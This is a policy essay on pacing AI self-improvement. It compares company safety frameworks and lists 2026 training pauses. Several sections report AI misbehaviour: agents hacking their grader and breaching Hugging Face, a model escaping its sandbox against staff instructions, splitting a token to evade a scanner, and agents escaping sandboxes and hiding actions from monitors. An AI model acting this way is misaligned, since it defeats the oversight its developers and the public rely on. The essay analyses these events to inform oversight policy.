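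IFP reasons in much the same way. It proposes steps that impose little burden, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research never becomes dangerous. These include legal duties to disclose how companies manage the risks, protection for whistleblowers, and at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that would advise officials and companies. IFP would leave pacing for later. The government would first specify which kinds of automated research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds based on careful analysis. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the use of existing AI.

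A bill called the FRONTIER Act, which thezvi describes in *AI #179 Part 2*, would combine small measures (reports on incidents and on the risks of internal use) with a drastic one (a power of emergency shutdown). He sees a weakness in its enforcement, which the bill assigns to a single official at the Commerce Department. If that official took no interest, nobody else could enforce it, because the bill would also permanently override state laws.

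The argument survives this objection in a narrower form. Weak evidence is enough to justify reporting duties, so governments have no excuse for waiting until the danger is proven before imposing them. But a report doesn't slow research, and during the months when officials are reading it and debating what to do, only the developer can stop the work quickly.

### Who would stop, who would slow and who would carry on

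Some people reject weighing probabilities altogether. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing from 90 km/h to 50 is not enough and you need to stop the car. (He changed the second figure to 85 after Amodei announced a 14-day waiting period.) He holds that anyone on track to destroy the world must take any chance to delay or prevent it, whatever rivals do. Under this view, no company can use a competitor as an excuse to continue, but the view doesn't address what happens if one company stops and its competitor doesn't.

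The blogger Scott Alexander makes that point against what he calls SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports working for a global pause but thinks it will probably fail. He argues that the outcome would then depend on whether the leading companies care about safety, and that a campaign to make the careful ones stop would leave fewer of them in the lead. In the rule, this means *d* could be negative, in which case no probability of danger would justify stopping. Thezvi agrees that a global pause is unlikely and that planning for its failure is sensible. But he rejects the excuse that someone else would do the dangerous work anyway, and he thinks people who quit the labs and explain why do help.

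The AI Futures Project also wants to stop now, but as the first step in a negotiation with China. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so it requires an international agreement. An early pause would show China that the United States was serious about one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland answers Alexander better than Häggström does, because he says what to do if the talks fail. However, he is proposing a national pause, and one company's pause would be a much weaker signal to China.

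Amodei thinks much less time would be enough. His case for slowing down, published in September, rests on two developments. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation. And during the attack on Hugging Face, the swarm of OpenAI agents also tried to hack the grader scoring them. The damage was minimal, but Amodei argues that an equally misaligned swarm with greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and that one capable of the internet takeover he fears might exist within 6 to 12 months. Acceleration makes the incident more worrying because it leaves less time to fix whatever caused it.

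He also says he didn't support a slowdown in 2023 because developers would have had little use for the extra time. The models of the day couldn't act coherently in the world or do much deceiving, so there was little bad behaviour to study, whereas today's models show plenty. He believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. In other words, *d* was close to zero in 2023 and is much higher now. His reason for changing his mind is persuasive, provided that developers do spend the time on alignment.

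This is not quite an argument for slowing down alone, though. Anthropic committed by itself to only one of the three steps Amodei proposed in September, giving outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Limits on the rate of progress were to come first from coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then from agreements with authoritarian governments. Coordinated pacing appealed partly because it would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. His waiting period in November was a modest unilateral step. Amodei says Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible, but that would require very strong evidence.

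Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, comes closer to endorsing unilateral slowdowns. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until shared safety standards exist. He is concerned partly because OpenAI monitors its models largely by reading the reasoning they write out as they work, and its tests show that it can rely on this less and less. Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down.

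Pachocki wants confidence in safety to limit how far companies scale, so a developer would need evidence of safety to continue, instead of evidence of danger to stop. That makes sense when the probability of danger is so hard to estimate. But he thinks the strongest argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, aligned AI to defend against dangerous AI, for instance by securing critical computer systems while there is still time. He also says OpenAI focuses its research on recursive self-improvement because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates* (2026) notes that Pachocki announces no immediate slowdown in his essay and that OpenAI still aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

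Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, agrees that each company should slow down when it sees a problem, but he doesn't think the industry needs to coordinate. In a post quoted by Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*, he argues that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he adds that companies face "significant liability" for harm, and that Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months without asking anyone else to do the same. He also thinks companies should devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of racing towards self-improvement.

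Zuckerberg believes that a company bears enough of the loss for its own interests to lead it to the right decision. That is plausible for faults that customers notice, but much less so for research inside a company, where a model can speed up work on its successor without giving any customer cause to complain. Liability also tends to arrive late. In August, Meta agreed to pay some $18 billion over claims that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers (The Express Tribune, *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown*, 2026). Those platforms had been in use for many years by then. If the danger is a loss of control over AI, a lawsuit afterwards is of little use.

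Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China won't, and The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* quotes him as saying that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away. He seems to have been addressing Americans who oppose data centres near their homes, but the argument applies to any slowdown, because a Chinese victory would be a second possible catastrophe to weigh against pausing. In the invented example, suppose a company's pause raised the chance of a Chinese victory by one percentage point, and that the loss would again be 1,000. This would add 10 to the expected loss from pausing and double the threshold to 3.3%. A long national pause might well raise the chance by that much or more, but a two-week pause at one company seems less likely to do so if its American rivals keep working.

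Bessent does favour some cooperation with China. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said in November that a new dialogue between the two governments would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said the governments had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. Neither measure would necessarily alert them to a company whose research was accelerating without an incident or a release.

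## What do the companies' own rules require?

Most frontier developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets out the safeguards the company promises to have in place at each level of capability. None clearly requires a developer to slow its research at the first signs of acceleration. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Its policy then called for security projects, closer monitoring and more reporting, but not a pause.

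### What counts as acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, gives two ways to reach the threshold for automated research. Anthropic could have models able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or it could "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to greater acceleration.

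Doubling the rate of progress is much harder than doubling what researchers get done. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate means making two years' gains in one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If compute still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of algorithmic progress in one.

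Cotra estimates how much extra research labour this would take. She assumes that labour and the computing power used for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace of discovery with the same chips takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she gives a range of four to nine times, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy discoveries faster. Her figure is very rough, but it is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. If she is even approximately right, the threshold is a late warning, because AI will have transformed the researchers' work well before overall progress doubles.

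OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, defines two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant" would have in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it lets the company produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustain that pace for several months.

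A fivefold speed-up is far beyond METR's estimate for Anthropic, so a company progressing at the estimated rate could be over Anthropic's threshold but far from meeting this test for OpenAI's Critical level. The speed-up must also be sustained, which delays the warning. If "several months" means four, OpenAI would have made 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace before it met the condition. The alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, might give an earlier warning, but it requires judging the highest levels of research, which are the hardest to measure.

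OpenAI intends to replace its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reported the plan in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI's 1 September assessment of its Astra model, *Path to Astra*, still linked to the April 2025 framework, and the company does not appear to have published a new one by early December. In May it published a separate document on compliance with Californian and European law, but OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach.

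The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The company reaches one when its use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, though the framework gives no figure for how much faster. It reaches the other when a model can do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at about the same cost. Meta's and xAI's 2025 frameworks had no threshold for automated research.

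### What the company must then do

At its research threshold, Anthropic plans to carry out ambitious security projects and examine its models systematically for signs of misalignment. It also plans to reach a state it calls "eyes on everything", in which it logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. The logging responds to a real danger of acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of its work.

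Other items on the list have little to do with the speed of research. One is for Anthropic to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes, which reward people for reporting them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed a version of this goal on 6 October with an automated system that it tested on its safeguards against biological weapons. That should make it harder for customers to misuse Claude, but it doesn't change how much Claude can speed up research.

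Anthropic recommends a much tougher standard for the whole industry. At this threshold, a developer should make a strong argument that even insiders, including its chief executive, could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that the models are unlikely to cause one themselves. It should treat the evidence with suspicion, because by then models may have produced much of it and may be able to manipulate it. A company that couldn't make this argument would presumably have to stop. But Anthropic says of these recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

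Anthropic's policy covers internal deployment mostly through reporting. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months, which must include any internal model that does large-scale research autonomously. If Anthropic concludes that a new internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and it can use the model in the meantime.

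Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate and whether development can continue. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, only if their case relies heavily on the risk that other developers already create. Once the research threshold is reached, Anthropic must also get an outside review if it has redacted so much of a report that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. METR's assessment suggests that such a review can be valuable, but reviewers have no power to stop the research.

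When a model reaches OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, the company must tighten security, mainly to prevent theft of the model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that a High rating in cybersecurity probably also requires safeguards against misaligned models in large-scale internal use. The self-improvement category has no equivalent, which is odd because it is mostly about internal use.

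OpenAI's Critical level comes closest to a compulsory slowdown. The company must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The chief executive decides after hearing from an internal advisory group, though a board committee can overrule him. But the halt may be brief, since the company itself sets the standard for ending it. Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in September, and OpenAI released it that month with stronger safeguards.

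| Framework and level | Threshold for automated research | What must follow | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Twice the old rate of progress, plausibly because of AI, or models that could replace all research staff | Security projects, monitoring, alignment tests and reports | Reporting, sometimes after use begins |
| OpenAI High, April 2025 | A mid-career engineer's worth of help for every researcher | Stronger security | Security controls only |
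| OpenAI Critical, April 2025 | A new generation in a fifth of the 2024 time, or a superhuman research scientist | A halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards | Safeguards apply during development |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | AI progress substantially faster because of AI, or a model that can do any AI team's work | Stronger security and a review of the safety argument | Review extends to large-scale internal use |

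### The promise Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's policy used to be stricter. From 2023, the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed it to deploy a model that had passed a capability threshold only once the matching safeguards were in place. If acceleration had taken the company past a research threshold before its safeguards were ready, it would have had to stop.

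By February 2026, Anthropic's policy had two research thresholds. A model would cross the lower one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate progress. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower one, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the company replaced the whole policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026). The current text has no threshold for automating entry-level research, although it says that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

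The new policy also dropped the unconditional promise to pause. Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If a careful company stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, it said, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic now promises to delay development on safety grounds mainly when it has a significant lead or strong evidence that its rivals are being careful too.

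The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, welcomed this change with reservations. Its paper *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that it is better for the company to be honest about constraints than to retain promises it won't follow in practice. GovAI also welcomes the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. It worries most that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

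The weakness in Anthropic's reasoning is that any developer can say its rivals are less careful, and if they all do, nobody pauses. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes the blog thezvi, reads the company's prospectus as confirming that it will do nothing on its own to pace its research except let in embedded evaluators. He adds that its core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Anthropic's later waiting period shows that he was slightly too pessimistic. Still, an unconditional promise would have been most useful when the commercial reasons to continue were strongest, and Anthropic gave it up before then.

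### Rules that depend on rivals

Anthropic's commitments about competitors apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the research threshold. They cover two situations in which Anthropic would delay its work:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
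- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument. It will delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

The most likely situation falls between the two. Suppose a rival is three months behind and nobody outside knows how good its safeguards are. Anthropic can't show that it is safely ahead or that its rival is careful, so neither commitment applies. Both require firm evidence about other companies, which keep most of it private, and Anthropic is free to continue when that evidence is missing. A delay under the first commitment can also end when a competitor catches up, even if the model is no safer.

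Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and in April it clarified that it was always free to do so. This means the policy does not forbid a unilateral slowdown, but the clarification does not oblige Anthropic to make one.

OpenAI has a narrower escape clause. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause harder to abuse. Everyone can also see a public release, whereas Anthropic's commitments depend on private facts about its rivals. Google DeepMind was vaguer, writing in February 2025 that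 its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

### Has Anthropic crossed its threshold?

On 6 November, the day after METR published its findings, Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. She was speaking for herself, not for METR, but a doubling that comes mostly from AI is close to what the policy describes.

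The match is approximate. METR's benchmark figure was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval that extended well to either side of 2. METR compared the past year with the period just before it, but the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. That comparison could give a lower ratio. However, AI was already giving some help before October 2025. Without that help, the old rate would have been lower and the true ratio higher.

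Anthropic had been close to the threshold since the summer. In August, it said publicly that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. The private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

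Anthropic also changed the wording of its threshold. In February, the policy spoke of compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in capabilities, not researchers' productivity. On 8 July, it revised the definition again to exclude cases where progress is much faster than it would have been without AI, but the overall rate is flat or falling. Anthropic said it wanted to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize". That is a fair reason, since progress at a steady rate is not runaway self-improvement. But the company narrowed its threshold a week before the date on which METR thinks it may have crossed it, and the two executives who propose such changes also judge the risk.

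On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, it said in an amendment to its prospectus that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The statements are consistent because the first concerns a single model and the second a forecast. Anthropic thus reached the same conclusion as Cotra, but did not say that it had already observed a doubling.

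A forecast is a sensible basis for the decision. Benchmarks measure the results of research that has already happened, and in an earlier amendment, on 2 November, Anthropic admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. By declaring the threshold met before the data were conclusive, the company did what proponents of acting on weak evidence recommend. But in the filing Anthropic doesn't identify the future models or specify how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, and METR could not publish the forecasts it saw. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

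The greater problem is that, although the rules helped Anthropic detect the acceleration early enough to be useful, they left the decision to slow down to the people running the company. Anthropic then said it was still "evaluating the implications", and its plans for this threshold do not call for a waiting period or a delay to training. Amodei announced both measures about three weeks later, as a choice by the company.

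### A safety case before training

In September 2026, OpenAI suggested a stricter rule that would require a safety case before any further frontier reinforcement learning run. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The rule would apply Pachocki's view that a developer should need evidence of safety to continue. A company could no longer gain time by arguing about whether it had crossed a threshold.

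OpenAI had already partly linked its precautions to acceleration. In August, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed rapid progress in the company's internal research, along with the Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities, as a reason to strengthen its safeguards urgently. But a safety case for a training run would most naturally address what the model might do during that run.

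Such a case might include evidence like OpenAI's newer monitoring system, which covers every reinforcement learning run with models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra and all internal use of the company's coding tool, Codex. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that, in a simulation of the July attack, the system could have alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but a test based on a known attack can't show how well the system would catch an unfamiliar one.

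Good monitoring would also do little to limit acceleration, since a well-behaved model can speed up research too. To address that, the developer would have to make a second case before using the finished model for research, explaining how its safety work would keep up with the faster progress. Someone else would have to judge that case, because otherwise the developer could approve its own. By the end of November, OpenAI's leaders were proposing shared standards under which developers would prove their safeguards before passing each capability limit, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they left open how anyone would enforce those limits.

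## What have developers done when they slowed down?

Frontier developers slowed parts of their work about a dozen times in 2026, usually because a model had broken out of a restricted environment or become dangerously good at hacking. Only one measure, the waiting period Anthropic announced in November, was aimed at recursive self-improvement.

| Company and date | What stopped | Why | What continued | When work could resume |
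|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before July | Staff access to a long-running model | The model evaded restrictions | Work with other models | After new tests, training and monitoring |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research | Hugging Face attack | Other research, customer products | Case by case, under tighter controls |
| OpenAI, two weeks after the attack | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Hugging Face attack | Tests of safeguards, other research, products | After OpenAI secured its training environments |
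| OpenAI, from 7 August | Astra work in ordinary research environments | Possible Critical cyber ability | Astra work in secure environments, other models | As each project met the new standard |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and Astra's abilities | Smaller training runs | After new safety and security requirements took effect |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | A model reached the internet | Security tests with AI agents | After repairs and better monitoring |
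| OpenAI, 28 September | Rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments, for several weeks | Probably break-ins during evaluations | Other training | Unclear |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Security and alignment, but no incident | Small-scale research | When Anthropic is satisfied with its progress |
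| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | Recursive self-improvement | Safety work, research with older models | 14 days after training ends |
| Anthropic, autumn | Full internal use of one model, general release of new ones | Misuse, in the case of the releases | Limited internal use | For releases, when Anthropic can detect misuse better |
| Meta, several months | Release of its Muse agent | Safety concerns | Unclear | Unclear |

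### A model that evaded its restrictions

The earliest of these slowdowns involved a model that OpenAI had trained to work alone for very long periods. It was good enough at this to disprove a well-known conjecture in geometry, but it was also persistent in getting around restrictions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun in which staff told the model to post its results only on Slack. The contest's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the sealed environment that should have kept it off the internet, and then posted the results on GitHub. In another case, it split an access token (a kind of password) into two pieces so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it.

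OpenAI withdrew its staff's access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions for longer and built a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions instead of one action at a time. Before restoring limited access, the company replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. For example, they missed a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, but the command timed out before it could run.

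OpenAI didn't disclose how long the pause lasted, and the public learned of it on 20 July, several weeks after it ended. Outsiders can confirm only one of the events that led to the pause. They can do so because the GitHub post was public and other contestants copied the model's method.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

On the same day, OpenAI responded to the discovery that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure during the Hugging Face attack. It shut down its container service, which provides the sealed environments where models run code during training. It also stopped frontier models on its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI restored a more restricted way to run code fairly quickly, then decided project by project what could resume. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power for reinforcement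 learning fell sharply while teams adapted.

As part of this response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It spent the time hardening its research environments, attacking them to look for weaknesses and extending its monitoring. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that other research and work on customer products continued.

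OpenAI told reporters in August that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, some of which were a response to Astra's abilities. But the pause came straight after the attack, and in September the company described the pause as keeping its promise to slow down when it couldn't make a system safe enough.

### Restricting Astra

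OpenAI had preliminary evidence by 7 August that Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Its Preparedness Framework requires a halt at that level, so its own rules partly forced the slowdown that followed. OpenAI restricted work on Astra to research environments with stronger security, which many projects did not yet have. Safety and alignment projects moved to these environments first. A significant number of projects were still waiting on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

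There is some outside confirmation of the effect on Astra's release. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that a White House official told Axios OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. The official was confirming what OpenAI had said it would do, not what was happening on its research clusters.

OpenAI later reported that in the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the loss. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

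The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats this as a measure of what a safety restriction achieves inside a company that wants it to work. That is a little harsh, because the restriction was meant to keep a dangerous model in a secure place, and it could do that even if the chips went to other models. But it seems to have done very little to slow research. The July limits, which applied to all frontier models that ran code, did reduce the computing power for reinforcement learning. This contrast is the best evidence from 2026 that a developer trying to slow its research needs to restrict more than its newest model.

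### The run that waited until 28 August

OpenAI held back for more than two weeks its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra. On 18 August, it said it was using smaller training runs and evaluations to gather more evidence of alignment before proceeding. It restarted the large run on 28 August and said four days later that new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

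OpenAI both wrote these requirements and decided that it had met them. It did publish one encouraging result, from a test modelled on the Hugging Face attack. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests instead of doing its assigned task, while Astra never did. This was a big improvement in a kind of behaviour that OpenAI already knew about.

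Just over three weeks after the restart, another OpenAI model, a research model, got onto the internet by exploiting a configuration error. OpenAI has not said that this model came from the run it had held back. Even so, the safeguards that OpenAI considered strong enough to resume training in August had not secured all of its research environments.

### The September pause

OpenAI responded with its broadest pause of the year. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and it must have restricted their internal use too, since it later announced that internal use had resumed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, which means it began on 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the escape to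 2 September, which would mean OpenAI waited 18 days before stopping, but that date is probably a typo for 20 September.

OpenAI kept some AI agents working during the pause, in teams that attacked its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart, and exploited misconfigured services and previously unknown flaws in open-source software. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it found, improved its systems for monitoring agents and shutting them down, and resumed training with internet access blocked.

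The company reported that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This leaves open whether a determined agent could find a difficult route, but it is more informative than a general assurance of safety, and the search did find real problems.

Outsiders can check parts of this account. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, during the tests, and that the Brotli project has published a record of it. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched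 every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs. None of this proves that training stopped for 11 days. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since said the September pause came at a "real competitive cost".

While training was still paused, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Like any delayed release, this may have slowed customers more than OpenAI's research.

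OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had also paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a "security sprint", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. The engineers used AI models to help secure the company's systems instead. Moving them may have delayed products without slowing research much.

### Anthropic in August

At the end of July, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 evaluation runs had shown that Claude had hacked three organisations. Yet when OpenAI announced its two-week pause, Anthropic said that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

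Less than two weeks later, in a post of 31 August titled *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. If those weeks came before the post, Anthropic had already paused some training when it was explaining why it didn't need a pause like OpenAI's. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, because pausing the higher-risk environments is a smaller step than pausing all reinforcement learning on the latest models. But the explanation made Anthropic's response look more different from OpenAI's than it was.

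### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Delaying pretraining was the most disruptive measure Amodei announced in November. Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Small-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its safety and security work by January, it will wait longer, but it has not published criteria for that decision.

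Anthropic has used some of the time to look for security problems. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Amodei says the delay helped the company move staff to this work and that they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems. It is hard to interpret that total without knowing roughly how serious the issues were.

The staff transfers may be more significant. The people who moved came mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) teams, and many of them would otherwise have been making models more capable or cheaper to run. Anthropic has also begun requiring that its most sensitive models train and run only on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, and it is reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pretraining data.

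The 14-day waiting period applies only to models that raise the frontier of capability, and it begins when training ends. If the company has judged the new model safe to use internally, staff may use it during the wait for safety and security research, but not to make the next generation more capable. Mynavi News describes the rule as a trial, and Amodei calls it a first step towards a speed limit.

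The safety exemption is sensible, because safety researchers need time with a new model before it starts helping to build its successor. But it requires Anthropic to sort research by purpose, which won't always be easy. A model that learns to find bugs in safety software can also find them in training software, and understanding better how models learn may help with both alignment and capabilities. A company in a hurry could classify many doubtful cases as safety work instead of refusing them, as a strict company would.

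Amodei argues that even a limited delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. He also says Anthropic may lengthen the period over time, and he wants a law requiring 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. For now, Anthropic's own period is a little under a quarter as long as the low end of what he thinks the law should require. (How much even the longer period would slow progress is a separate question.)

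Anthropic also delayed the full internal deployment of a frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article about Amodei's plans, reports that releases will resume when Anthropic is better at flagging misuse. Delaying internal deployment slows research directly, unlike a pause in releases. If research continued at full speed during such a pause, the gap between the models Anthropic has and those the public can see would grow.

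Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly confirmed how it is applying these measures. METR's access for its acceleration assessment ended on 29 October, a month before the announcement. Embedded evaluators would be well placed to check, and Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them. But thezvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

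### Meta and Google

Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months, by Zuckerberg's account, but the delay may not have slowed the company's own research. In August, Meta disclosed that Muse had hacked another company after a misconfigured security test gave it internet access. It is unclear whether the hack caused the delay or Meta was already holding the agent back.

Google does not appear to have slowed anything, although it had the kind of incident that led other companies to pause. In September, it disclosed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test of its cyber abilities in May. According to KTVU, Google made this public after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.

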